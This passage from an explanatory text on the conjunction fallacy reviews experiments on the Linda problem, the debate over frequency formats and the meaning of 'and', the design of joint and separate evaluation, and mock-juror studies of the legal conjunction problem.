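The product is below the 40% she started with but above her 18% for heart attacks among all the men, so her answers together break the conjunction rule. The same would happen with any estimate above about 31% for the share of older men. Multiplying keeps the product below the first step in the chain, but not necessarily below a component that the forecaster has judged separately. She would have to compare the product with her 18% to find the conflict, then revise one of her answers to resolve it.

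## A thousand women like Linda

In the health survey, students made far fewer errors when they counted men out of 100 than when they estimated percentages. The psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) built a much broader argument on results like this in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*. Frequentist statisticians use "probability" only for how often something happens over many cases. For them, whether Linda is a bank teller lies outside probability theory, because there is only one Linda. Gigerenzer proposed that untrained people think the same way. If so, they should do much better when asked how many women like Linda are bank tellers.

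Gigerenzer relied mainly on two experiments by Klaus Fiedler, in which every participant judged both events. When people ranked the statements about Linda by probability, 91% of 44 broke the conjunction rule in one experiment and 83% of 23 in the other. When they estimated how many women fitted each description, 22% of 44 and 17% of 23 broke it. Gigerenzer concluded that the fallacy "largely disappears" with frequencies.

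Fiedler had changed two things at once, because one version asked for ranks and the other for numbers. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, asked for numbers in both versions, which described an opinion poll of 200 women who all resembled Linda. Of 23 students who estimated how many of the 200 fitted each description, 13% broke the rule, compared with 67% of 24 students who estimated probabilities for one woman picked at random from the 200. The word "probability" therefore seems to cause many of the errors. Asking for ranks may also cause many. In a related study described by Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, 84% of 25 people broke the rule when they ranked groups of women by size, although the wording may explain part of that.

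Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation is that "probability" has many everyday meanings. They asked 18 students who had done the Linda problem to explain the word as if to someone who didn't know it. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Twenty other students explained "frequency", and 54 of their 55 paraphrases referred to numbers. Tversky and Kahneman had suggested that a stated number of cases helps people picture individuals. But when Hertwig and Gigerenzer described a single Linda and left out the figure of 200, while still asking for frequencies, only 16% of 25 students broke the rule.

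### Both questions or only one

In a 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky agreed that counts help people who judge both events, but thought this was because counts make the overlap easier to notice. If they were right, someone who sees only one of the events would still judge by resemblance when counting, because she has no overlap to notice.

To test this, they gave three groups of students a shortened sketch of Linda and asked them to suppose that 1,000 women fitted it. The first group estimated how many were high school teachers (a filler item), how many were bank tellers, and how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group estimated only the teachers and the bank tellers, and the third only the teachers and the "bank tellers and active feminists".

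In joint evaluation, 64% of the students obeyed the conjunction rule. In separate evaluation, the median answer was "13-20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for bank tellers who are active feminists. The median estimate for the compound event was therefore more than two and a half times that for its component.

This result is the main evidence that joint evaluation matters. In the 1983 study, the two statements about Linda ranked in the same order in joint and separate evaluation. Here, most people who saw both categories gave consistent numbers, while the separate groups, given the same sketch and wording, showed a large conjunction effect. Still, more than a third of the students who saw both categories committed the fallacy.

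The 1996 figures for joint and separate evaluation aren't directly comparable, but Hertwig and Gigerenzer got averages for both modes with a question about spelling. Students estimated how many of the roughly 2,000 words on four pages of a novel were seven-letter words ending in "ing", and how many were seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has an "n" in sixth place. Two groups of 31 students, each judging only one kind of word, gave averages of 425 for "ing" and 212 for "n". Another 31 students judged both, and their averages of 282 for "ing" and 457 for "n" were in the right order, though 26% of them committed the fallacy. The average for "n" was more than twice as high in joint evaluation, perhaps because the "ing" question reminded students of words they had not thought of.

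Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, denied ever claiming that frequencies make all such errors disappear. He and his colleagues had proposed models of when frequency judgments are and aren't accurate. The 1991 chapter does say "largely", although its title doesn't. He also objected that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted herself. But he called the result interesting, and it still needed an explanation.

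### Friends and colleagues

Ralph Hertwig, who worked with Gigerenzer, suggested in 1997 that students might read "bank tellers and active feminists" as everyone in either group, which logicians call the union. Someone who says "We invited friends and colleagues to the party" usually uses "and" this way. The conjunction rule is about the intersection, the people in both groups. A student who had the union in mind would include feminists who had never worked in a bank, so her number should be at least as high as the number of bank tellers.

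The 1983 wording, "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", doesn't have this ambiguity, because both descriptions are plainly about one woman. Kahneman and Tversky introduced the ambiguity by changing the phrase to fit a question about 1,000 women.

Hertwig tested his explanation on students in Munich, with 30 in each of three separate groups. Like Kahneman and Tversky, he asked about 1,000 women and used high school teachers as the filler. Mellers and colleagues report the estimates:

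| Category | Mean per 1,000 | Median per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| bank tellers | 132 | 95 |
| bank tellers and active feminists | 337 | 250 |
| bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement | 125 | 23 |

The conjunction effect was large when the phrase used "and" but absent when it used "who are", which is hard to read as a union. Of the students who judged the "and" phrase, 30% asked the experimenter, unprompted, whether it meant the union or the intersection. He told them to use whichever meaning seemed more appropriate.

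These results suggest that at least some of the 1996 effect came from the wording. They are less conclusive about "who are". Answers varied so much that, with 30 students in a group, the data are still compatible with a true conjunction effect of about 75 women per 1,000. Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that his own participants had read it as a union. He also thought "who are" was a strong hint that only some of the bank tellers counted.

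### Three experiments with an arbiter

Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in what they called an adversarial collaboration. The opponents designed the studies and made predictions, and Mellers collected the data. Hertwig proposed a new phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". He expected "and are" to rule out the union and remove the effect. Kahneman agreed to the phrase but expected the effect to remain.

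All three experiments used separate evaluation, with questions about groups of 100 people rather than 1,000. Besides Linda, they used a new character, James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family who had gone to Asia to learn crafts. His likely component was "artists" and his unlikely one was "Republicans".

The first experiment gave each student one target category and one filler: high school teachers for Linda, unemployed people for James. The students were undergraduates at Ohio State University, with an average of 108 in each group. After seeing the results, each side could propose one more experiment. Hertwig chose to remove the fillers, and Mellers ran this version with Ohio State undergraduates, about 96 to a group. Kahneman chose five fillers and asked people to rank all six categories before estimating numbers, which made the task more like the original one. About 40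 Berkeley undergraduates served in each group of that experiment. The average estimates per 100 people were:

| Sketch and category | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Linda: both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Linda: both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| James: artists | 41.0 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
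| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
| James: both, joined by "and" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 |
| James: both, joined by "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |

With one filler, Linda produced the effect whether the phrase was "and" or "and are", as Kahneman had predicted. "Bank tellers who are feminists", the phrase that had removed the effect in Munich, also produced it in Ohio, averaging 34.6 against 24.6 for bank tellers. "Feminist bank tellers", with no joining word, averaged 32.3. The one exception was "feminists who are bank tellers", which describes the same women as "bank tellers who are feminists" but averaged 27.6, not significantly above the figure for bank tellers.

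James produced no significant effect with any phrase in that experiment. The researchers suspected that his two components were too close together, at 41.0 and 28.9, compared with 58.1 and 24.6 for Linda. The filler may have contributed to this, since students thought 55.3 of 100 people like James were unemployed, more than they thought were artists.

Without fillers, "and are" no longer produced a conjunction effect for either character. For Linda, estimates averaged 21.4 for bank tellers and 21.8 for the compound event. Separate evaluation therefore doesn't always produce the effect, even with a sketch written to encourage it. The ambiguous "and" still produced it, and for James the estimate more than doubled, from 19.8 for Republicans to 42.7 for "Republicans and artists". That is close to the 45.1 for artists alone, as one would expect if many people were counting artists who weren't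 Republicans. With five fillers, both phrases produced the effect for both characters.

Even without fillers, the estimate for Linda's compound event looks high. If 21.4 of 100 women like her are bank tellers, about 21.8 can be feminist bank tellers only if practically all the bank tellers are feminists.

### Why did the fillers matter?

Neither side had predicted that removing the fillers would make "and are" behave differently from "and". Kahneman wrote that it came as "a complete surprise". Both men thought that a filler leads people to compare categories, and some of the answers support this. In the experiment with one filler, about two-thirds of the students gave numbers for the target and the filler that added up to 100, although the instructions didn't require it. In Munich only a third did the equivalent. In both places, conjunction effects were more common among these students than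 among the others. Among the Ohio students whose numbers didn't add up to 100, the effect disappeared for "and" and "who are" but remained for "and are".

Kahneman guessed, after the fact, that comparing categories encourages people to judge by resemblance. Someone who has to compare feminist bank tellers with high school teachers pictures a typical member of each category and asks which is more like Linda. Someone with only one category to consider reads it more carefully and notices that "and are" narrows the group. On this view ambiguity did not matter much, since "and" and "and are" gave almost the same results whenever there were fillers. The view doesn't explain as well why people who read a single category carefully would notice the restriction in "and are" but miss it in "and". Kahneman suggested ways to test his explanation, such as distracting people while they answer.

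Hertwig agreed that ambiguity mattered less in the experiments with fillers, but thought it explained the experiment without them well. He also argued that fillers can create a conjunction effect by changing the estimates for the components. The estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 in the experiment with no fillers to 14.3 in the one with five, while the estimate for the compound event with "and are" hardly changed. A researcher might therefore produce or remove the effect by choosing different fillers.

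This fits the experiment with five fillers, but not the one with a single filler. With one filler, the estimate for bank tellers was slightly higher than without fillers, and the difference came from the compound event, which averaged 40.2 instead of 21.8. The experiment with five fillers also added a ranking task and used students at another university, so it can't isolate the effect of the fillers.

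Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of conjunction effects with frequencies, and Kahneman conceded that the experiments had found conditions in which people don't judge by resemblance.

### Shading the circles

Kahneman had also suggested testing the union reading directly by having people mark what they had counted on a Venn diagram, with overlapping circles for bank tellers and feminists. Hertwig and colleagues ran this test in Berlin with 119 people, mostly students, in three separate groups and without filler items. Each person estimated one number out of 100 women like Linda, then shaded the matching part of the diagram.

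The average was 7.1 for "bank tellers" and 8.4 for "feminist bank tellers", not a significant difference. For "bank tellers and active feminists" it was 21.8. Of the 59 people who judged this phrase, 14 shaded the union and averaged 59.1. The other 45 shaded the intersection and averaged 10.2, which was not significantly above the figure for bank tellers. The 14 who shaded the union thus produced nearly all of the conjunction effect. Almost half of the 59 had also asked the experimenter what "and" meant.

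People shaded the diagram after they had given their number, so someone who had written 60 might have shaded a large area to match. Hertwig and colleagues reply that people who had judged only one category had no mistake to cover up. This seems reasonable, and the questions to the experimenter came before the shading. The result is good evidence for Hertwig's account of "and" when there are no fillers. It doesn't explain why the Ohio students gave such high numbers for "and are" and "feminist bank tellers" when there was a filler.

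*On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (Tentori and Crupi, 2011) disputed both the argument and the data. Its two new experiments used the same procedure to check how people understood "and", and their results contradicted the Berlin results.

### The replication

The largest test of the 2001 results came twenty years later. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* reports a preregistered replication, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting data. They recruited 1,032 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned them to four groups of about 250 to 260. Each group judged one category for Linda and one for James: the likely component, the unlikely component, the compound event worded with "and", or the compound event worded with "and are". There were no fillers.

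For Linda, the average estimates were 9.9 bank tellers per 100 women, 18.8 for the conjunction worded with "and", and 19.6 for the conjunction worded with "and are". Both conjunction estimates were higher than the bank teller estimate by about half a standard deviation (0.49 and 0.50), or half the typical spread of answers within a group. A Bayesian analysis favored no difference between the two wordings by more than ten to one over "and" producing higher estimates. This is strong evidence against the union reading as the main cause in this sample.

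It also conflicts with the 2001 experiment it most resembles, which had no fillers either and found no effect for "and are". Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the earlier result had a margin of error of only about six women per 100 either way, and the replication found a gap of nearly ten. The participants were different, however. The Ohio students had put the number of bank tellers at 21.4, more than twice the online workers' figure, which left less room for a higher estimate of the compound event. The replication found a conjunction effect without fillers, so they aren't necessary for one, but it couldn't test whether they make the effect larger.

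There was again no effect for James. Estimates averaged 18.4 for Republicans, compared with 15.2 for the compound event with the wording "and" and 15.6 with "and are". The replication attributes this to James being a less typical artist than Linda was a feminist. Online workers thought that 58.4 of 100 women like Linda were feminists, but that only 36.2 of 100 people like James were artists. Earlier research had found that the effect is more likely when one component seems very probable and the other very improbable.

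The 2001 results follow the same pattern. The table gives the gap between the two components for each test of "and are", and how far the compound event came out above the unlikely component:

| Test | Gap between components | Compound event minus unlikely component |
|---|---|---|
| James, one filler | 12.1 | 3.1 |
| James, replication | 17.8 | −2.8 |
| James, no filler | 25.3 | 0.2 |
| Linda, no filler | 26.3 | 0.4 |
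| Linda, one filler | 33.5 | 15.6 |
| Linda, five fillers | 33.6 | 8.5 |
| James, five fillers | 34.4 | 8.7 |
| Linda, replication | 48.6 | 9.7 |

The effect was significant in all four tests with a gap above 30 and in none of the four with a smaller gap. Fillers may therefore matter partly because they push the estimates for the components apart, as Hertwig suspected. This pattern is promising, but it comes from only eight tests, and some of it follows from the arithmetic, since a group that happens to give a low number for bank tellers will show both a larger gap and a larger conjunction effect.

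The replication also asked people about the United States population, without any sketch. Each person gave three related estimates on one page. On average, people who judged bank tellers estimated that 8.6% of all Americans, 21.5% of women and 9.9% of men were bank tellers. The figure for all Americans has to lie between the other two, but it was lower than both. Some people may have misread the question about women as asking what share of bank tellers are women. Either way, seeing related questions together didn't make their answers consistent.

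## What a comparison of separate groups can show

Most of the conjunction effects with counts came from separate evaluation, so nobody in those experiments gave two answers that conflicted. Hertwig thought this made the results hard to interpret. Psychologists usually call separate evaluation a between-subjects design, and he wrote in the paper by Mellers and colleagues that such designs "are strange animals." He cited, among other work, an experiment that the psychologist Michael Birnbaum published in 1999.

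### Is 9 larger than 221?

Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was, from 1 for "very very small" to 10 for "very very large". One group rated 9, another rated 221, and the average rating was higher for 9. Presumably nobody in either group believed that 9 is larger than 221. Birnbaum proposed that people can't call a number large without comparing it to something, and that different numbers make them think of different comparisons. They compare 9 with other single-digit numbers, where it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, where it is small. If so, the two groups used different standards, and the order of their averages doesn't show which number people think is larger.

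In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) repeated Birnbaum's experiment with 444 online workers and found that many people had apparently just copied the number they saw. On the original 1-to-10 scale, 9 averaged 6.10 and 221 averaged 4.51, much as Birnbaum had reported. Of those who saw 9, 55% rated it 9, but those who saw 221 couldn't copy it because the scale stopped at 10. The order reversed when other workers answered by dragging a slider with no numbers on it, with averages of 2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221. It also reversed in a second experiment with a scale from 1 to 1,000, where 9 averaged 29 and 221 averaged 218.

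Birnbaum's general warning still holds. On the slider, where copying was impossible, separate groups gave 9 a higher size rating than 009 (2.43 against 1.94) and −2 a higher one than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). The extra zeros probably made people think of three-digit numbers, and the minus sign of negative ones. Research on gambling offers a closer parallel to the conjunction effect. People who see only one gamble can find it more attractive when it includes a small possible loss, although the loss can only make it worse. Leong and colleagues cite evidence that this happens because people compare such a gamble with others that can lose money.

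### Ratings, ranks and counts

"Large" has no fixed meaning, and neither do the points on a scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", so two groups can give different ratings without either being wrong. In 1983, separate groups gave average ratings of 3.3 for the bank teller and 4.5 for the feminist bank teller, but they may have had different ideas of what counts as likely. Ranks are less open to this objection if both groups rank the same filler items, because the fillers give them a common standard.

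Counts are different, because "132 out of 1,000" means the same thing whoever writes it. In Hertwig's Munich experiment, the average was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". If the second group was counting women who were both, the two averages' errors must add up to at least 205, because the true number of feminist bank tellers can't exceed the true number of bank tellers. At least one average must therefore be off by more than 100.

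Hertwig nevertheless applied the warning to counts as well. He quoted *Judgments of Proportions* (Varey, Mellers and Birnbaum, 1990), which recommends extreme caution when comparing judgments from separate groups. One task in that paper was to judge the percentage of white dots in a square, which also has a fixed meaning. Hertwig's own data gave another reason for caution, because both "and" and "who are" produced a conjunction effect only among the students whose numbers for the target category and the filler added up to 1,000. Someone who divides 1,000 women between banks and high schools isn't really estimating the number of bank tellers, even though that was the question.

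Even when meanings are fixed, the question itself can give people information. A commuter who is asked about snow with a late train may suppose that the researcher has seen a forecast of snow. If she says 32%, and another commuter asked only about a late train says 25%, both answers could be reasonable because they are based on different information. This seems unlikely to matter much for Linda, whose possible jobs and hobbies are obviously guesses. It is harder to rule out for Mr. P., the importer with a smuggling conviction. Students who read that he might have killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police could have taken this as a hint that the employee knew something.

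### The heuristic and the rule

Kahneman and Tversky defended separate evaluation in their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, arguing that it shows the heuristic (here, judging by resemblance) on its own, because nothing prompts people to check their answers against a rule. Joint evaluation shows how people reconcile the heuristic with the rule when they can notice a conflict.

They also compared the method to a drug trial. In an ordinary trial, no patient takes both the drug and the placebo, yet doctors accept a difference between the two groups as evidence that the drug works.

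Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the questions. This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody in the separate groups contradicted herself. The comparison with a clinical trial is weaker on the point that worried Birnbaum. Researchers in a trial measure both groups' blood pressure with the same kind of instrument, whereas each person in a conjunction experiment decides how to turn a feeling of likelihood into a number, and the question may affect how she does it.

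Gigerenzer welcomed Kahneman and Tversky's switch from conjunction "fallacy" to conjunction "effect" in their reply. But he defined real inconsistency very narrowly. Kahneman and Tversky had described their earlier study of seven-letter words in one paper as a comparison of separate groups, and in another as a test in which the same people answered both questions, with other tasks in between. Even if the second description was right, Gigerenzer didn't think the result showed internal inconsistency, because it depended on people seeing the questions at different times. This seems too lenient. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that a train has a 25% chance of being late on a particular morning, then says on Tuesday, with no news in between, that there is a 32% chance of both snow and a late train that same morning. The two answers can't both be right, even though they were given on different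 days.

Gigerenzer also mentions a 1990 finding by Macdonald and Gilhooly that people judged "bank teller" more likely when "feminist bank teller" was also present. Joint evaluation can therefore change the estimate for the component as well as for the compound event. If people avoid the fallacy by raising their estimate for the component, their estimate for the compound event may be as inflated as before.

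### Does seeing both questions give the game away?

Many psychologists avoid joint evaluation because they expect participants to work out what the experiment is about and answer accordingly. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, tested this by giving both versions of three classic experiments to the same 89 students at Wichita State University. They presented the versions in random order, so the students' first answers also provided a comparison of separate groups.

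In one of Lambdin and Shaffer's experiments, Wichita students imagined awarding or denying custody of a child to one of two parents. Parent A was average in every way, while Parent B had strong points and serious drawbacks. In the original study, most people awarded custody to B when asked to award it and denied it to B when asked to deny it. The Wichita students mostly favored A in both versions, whether the researchers analyzed all the answers or only the first ones.

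The other two effects remained. One came from the "Asian disease problem", in which 600 people are expected to die. Students chose between a program with a certain result and a gamble, described in one of two equivalent ways, either by how many people would be saved or by how many would die. The other effect came from two pairs of lotteries. In the first pair, one lottery was plainly better because it paid at least as well for every color of marble. The second pair contained the same two lotteries, but merging some colors made the worse one look better.

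Lambdin and Shaffer report the first answers and the totals, and subtracting one from the other gives the second answers:

| Question | Choice | When it came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, people saved | certain result | 76% of 45 | 48% of 44 |
| Disease, deaths | certain result | 27% of 44 | 40% of 45 |
| Lotteries, plain pair | better lottery | 96% of 45 | 95% of 44 |
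| Lotteries, disguised pair | better lottery | 39% of 44 | 27% of 45 |

Joint and separate evaluation produced effects in the same direction but of different sizes, although Lambdin and Shaffer conclude that the results were the same. In the disease problem, the gap between the two descriptions was 49 percentage points among first answers and 8 among second answers. The first question evidently influenced the second answer, as Kahneman and Tversky would expect. In the lotteries, students who had just seen the plain pair did no better on the disguised one, and the drop from 39% to 27% could easily be chance. Seeing a related question seems to help only when people notice how the two are related, which was also the case with Linda.

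Lambdin and Shaffer then asked 72 other students to say what the researchers were trying to find out. They marked the answers leniently. For the disease problem, for example, they accepted any mention of wording affecting the choice. Even so, only 7% guessed correctly for the custody case, 32% for the disease problem and 3% for the lotteries. The students had understood the task, since 88% got an easy practice example right. Experts also failed to predict which experiment's purpose would be easiest to guess. Of 46 members of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, a research association, 54% expected the custody case to be completely transparent, compared with 17% for the disease problem.

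These results are good evidence against the worry that participants usually guess the hypothesis. They are less relevant to Kahneman and Tversky's argument, which doesn't require participants to guess the hypothesis. A student can notice that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller without guessing what the experimenter expects. None of the three experiments involved a compound event and its component, so they can't show how often people notice that kind of overlap.

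Researchers who use joint evaluation often put other questions or a delay between the two versions to hide the connection. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, tested whether this helps in three experiments. The experiments covered choices between risky options, as in the disease problem, and judgments of a single thing described positively or negatively, such as meat that is 75% lean or 25% fat. Both kinds of framing effect appeared without other questions or a delay, and they found no convincing evidence that hiding the connection was worthwhile. Lambdin and Shaffer similarly found no significant difference between students who saw both versions on one page and those who saw them on separate pages, although their study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

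Aczel and colleagues suggest that people may not regard the two descriptions as equivalent, so different answers might not be incoherent. That defense is harder to make for compound events. A person may reasonably feel that "200 saved" and "400 dead" emphasize different things, but there cannot be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, whatever the descriptions emphasize.

### Putting both measures on one scale

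One way to compare a fallacy rate with a gap between two groups' averages is to turn the gap into a percentage. For two groups of students in Munich, this could be the percentage of random pairs, one student from each group, in which the student who judged "bank tellers and active feminists" gives a higher number than the one who judged "bank tellers".

The averages were 337 and 132, and Mellers and colleagues give standard deviations of 293 and 149. If the answers in each group followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the difference between two randomly chosen students would also follow one:

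Average difference: 337 − 132 = 205

Standard deviation of the difference: √(293² + 149²) ≈ 329

Zero is then 205/329, or about 0.62, standard deviations below the average difference, and about 73% of a normal curve lies above that point. So the compound event would get the higher number in about 73% of random pairs. With only 30 students in each group, the margin of error around that estimate extends from about 60% to 84%.

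The data don't follow a normal curve. A normal curve with an average of 132 and a standard deviation of 149 would have nearly a fifth of the students giving a negative number of bank tellers. The answers were skewed, with a few very high numbers pulling the averages above the medians. The problem is worse for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", which had an average of 125 and a standard deviation of 171. The same calculation gives 49%, as if there were no difference from plain bank tellers, but the medians were 23 and 95. Anyone with the individual answers could avoid this problem by counting the pairs.

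Even an exact count of pairs wouldn't be a fallacy rate. Two groups with identical answers would give 50%, leaving ties aside, whereas people who all obey the conjunction rule have a fallacy rate of 0%. Suppose three commuters put the chance of a late train at 5%, 15% and 25%, and each puts snow with a late train one point lower, at 4%, 14% and 24%. None of them commits the fallacy. But if we compare every estimate for the compound event with every estimate for the component, the compound event is higher in three of the nine pairs, or 33%. If each commuter then raises the estimate for snow with a late train by two points, to 6%, 16% and 26%, all three commit the fallacy, but the share of pairs rises only to 67%. The 73% from Munich therefore doesn't mean that 73% of students would have committed the fallacy if they had judged both categories, and it can't show whether joint evaluation would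 have reduced the error.

A filler that both groups rank allows a safer comparison. In the Mr. P. problem, 50% of the students who saw the killing with a motive ranked it above drug addiction, compared with 23% of those who saw it without one. If every student had ranked both versions, and neither ranking had affected the other, at most 23% could have put both above drug addiction. At least 27% would therefore have put only the version with the motive above it and committed the fallacy.

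The 27% is a minimum, because some students could have made the error while ranking both versions above addiction, or both below it. It is also uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and it assumes that students didn't take the motive as a hint. But it can at least be compared with a fallacy rate. If only 5% of a similar group committed the fallacy when they saw both versions, that would be good evidence that joint evaluation helped. A rate of 40% would leave the question open, since the rate with separate evaluation might have been 40% too.

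Lambdin and Shaffer's design avoids most of this guesswork by having everyone judge both events in random order. The first answers give the gap between separate groups, and the second answers show how much that gap changes once people have seen the other question. Each person's pair of answers shows whether that person committed the fallacy.

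## Mock jurors judging each element and the whole case

A juror in a civil trial judges a compound event and all of its components in one sitting. Suppose Bill buys a house from Steve, discovers that the plumbing is failing, and sues for fraud because Steve had described the plumbing as "excellent". Bill has to prove several things, called the elements of the claim, including that Steve knew the statement was false and that Bill lost money by relying on it. In most civil cases the standard of proof is "more likely than not", or a probability above 50%.

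Suppose the evidence makes each of two independent elements 70% likely. The probability that both are true is:

0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49

With four such elements it is much lower:

0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.24

In both cases Bill has proved every element to the required standard, yet his whole claim is probably false. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. *The Conjunction Problem* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) gives the example of a negligence claim with three elements that are each 60% probable, which makes the whole claim 21.6% probable. A jury will find for the claimant if it checks the elements one at a time, but for the defendant if it considers the probability of the whole claim.

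Allen and Lively (2004), in *Burdens of Persuasion in Civil Cases*, describe a conflict between two accepted principles. Trials should keep errors down, but the standard jury instruction applies the burden of proof to each element instead of to the whole case. In 100 cases with four independent elements, each 70% likely to be true, a jury that always found for the claimant would be wrong about 76 times.

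The problem is smaller when the elements are connected. If Bill's first element being true raises the probability of the second to 90%, the probability of both is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, and he wins on either approach.

### Two elements or four

*Paradoxes and Probabilities* (Irvine, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, reports four experiments on how ordinary people handle such cases. In the first, 766 online workers read about Bill and Steve. When the evidence was strong, Steve's plumber had told him that the repair would last about a year, and Bill had hired an excellent inspector. When it was weak, the plumber had called the repair permanent, and Bill's cheap inspector had warned him to be careful.

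About half the participants judged a claim with four elements: that the statement was important to the sale, that Steve knew it was false, that Bill reasonably believed it, and that his losses came from relying on it. The others judged a claim with only two of these. Everyone estimated the probability of each element and the probability that Bill had proved his overall case, and also chose a winner.

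The strength of the evidence had a large effect on people's estimates for the overall case, which averaged 82% with strong evidence and 53% with weak evidence. The number of elements made no significant difference, with averages of 66% for two and 68% for four. Bill won 75% of the verdicts with two elements and 74% with four.

Irvine also multiplied each person's own estimates for the elements. The average results were:

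| Evidence | Elements | Product of the person's own estimates | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | two | 45% | 52% |
| Weak | four | 30% | 54% |
| Strong | two | 76% | 81% |
| Strong | four | 66% | 82% |

The products of the element estimates fell by 10 to 15 points when there were more elements, while the overall estimates rose slightly. Different groups judged the two-element and four-element claims. But each person judged all the elements of one claim as well as the claim itself, and that didn't lead them to take the number of elements into account.

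Asking about the elements first raised the average overall estimate to 70%, from 65% when the overall question came first. In the health survey, by contrast, an extra question about age had cut the error rate by about half. Irvine also describes a six-hour mock trial in which Wiggins and Breckler (1990) compared ordinary verdict forms with forms that asked jurors to decide on several elements first. The form did not affect who won, but jurors who decided on the elements first awarded higher damages.

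Irvine argues against the possibility that people thought the elements were so closely connected that two more hardly mattered, because the estimates for different elements were only moderately correlated (at most 0.57). This is weak evidence, because the correlations show whether people who rated one element highly also rated another highly, not whether any of them thought that one element made another more likely.

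The second experiment provides better evidence. Irvine gave 93 people the weak version with all four elements and varied the jury instructions. Under one set of instructions, jurors were to find for Bill if every element was more probably true than not. Under the other, they could find against him even then. Bill won 57% of the verdicts under the first set and 54% under the second, but with fewer than 50 people in each group, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

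The two groups' average estimates were 58% and 56% for the overall case, but 49% and 50% for the single element that Steve knew his statement was false. If everyone had obeyed the conjunction rule, neither group's average could have been higher for the whole case than for one of its elements. Some people must therefore have rated the whole case above this element, which no connection between the elements can justify. The wording may excuse a few of them, since they were asked whether Bill had "proven" the whole case but whether each element had "occurred".

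### Averaging the elements

In the third experiment, Irvine replaced the detailed evidence with numbers. Each of 251 people saw 12 versions of Bill's case, with a stated probability for each of two elements. Irvine told them that the elements were independent and explained what this meant. Another page explained probability and included a short quiz, with questions such as the chance of getting two heads in a row. About half saw this page before the cases, and the rest saw it afterwards.

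| Stated probabilities | Product | Simple average | Mean answer, quiz first | Mean answer, quiz last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 18% | 45% | 43% | 48% |
| 40% and 90% | 36% | 65% | 55% | 57% |
| 60% and 60% | 36% | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| 70% and 70% | 49% | 70% | 67% | 68% |
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 90% | 87% | 88% |

When two elements were each 70% likely, people rated the whole case 67% likely on average, although the product is 49%. That average obeyed the conjunction rule because it was below 70%. When the elements differed in likelihood, the average answer broke the rule. For example, people gave an average of 43% for a case whose weaker element was 30% likely.

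Irvine then compared each person's 12 answers with the answers that several simple rules would give. For instance, someone who answers 64% for elements at 60% and 70% is 1 point from the average and 22 points from the product. Irvine assigned each person to the rule with the smallest average distance, or to no rule if that distance was more than 10 points.

The fourth experiment used the same method with 399 people, but described the elements in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One group of 124 turned these words into percentages for both elements before estimating the overall case on the same page. The table shows how many people fitted each rule:

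| Best-fitting rule | Third experiment, quiz first | Third experiment, quiz last | Fourth experiment, own percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two | 71 | 68 | 75 |
| Multiply | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| Take the lower | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| Take the higher | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Always follow the same element | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| No clear rule | 17 | 28 | 14 |
| Total | 130 | 121 | 124 |

Only 8% of the people in the third experiment multiplied the elements' probabilities, and 5% of those who wrote their own percentages in the fourth did so. The quiz seems to have helped a little, since 12% of those who took it first multiplied, compared with 4% of the others.

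Averaging would also explain the first experiment, because four elements at 70% have the same average as two at 70%. It can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. Adding a third element at 95% to a claim with two at 70%, all independent, lowers the probability of the whole claim from 49% to 47%, but someone who averages will raise the estimate from 70% to 78%.

Showing people the components is therefore not enough to make their overall judgment coherent. Fischhoff had found something similar when he gave 36 people the probabilities of three events as percentages and asked for the chance that all three would happen. Over 12 sets of events, 16 people broke the conjunction rule at most twice, and another 16 broke it at least ten times. Those who knew the rule could easily apply it to the numbers, but the others had no reason to treat the lowest number as an upper limit.

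### The best overall story

Some legal scholars think that jurors shouldn't multiply the probabilities of the elements. Allen and Stein (2013), in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, argue that the burden of proof requires jurors to decide which side's story makes the most sense, given how coherent it is and how much of the evidence it covers. They call this relative plausibility and think it describes what courts do. Pardo and Allen (2018), in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, defend the theory against rival theories meant to preserve a probability threshold despite the conjunction problem.

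Irvine illustrates the idea with a juror who gives the claimant's explanation a 35% probability, the defendant's 25%, and all other explanations together 40%. The claimant wins because her explanation is better than the defendant's, even though it is probably false.

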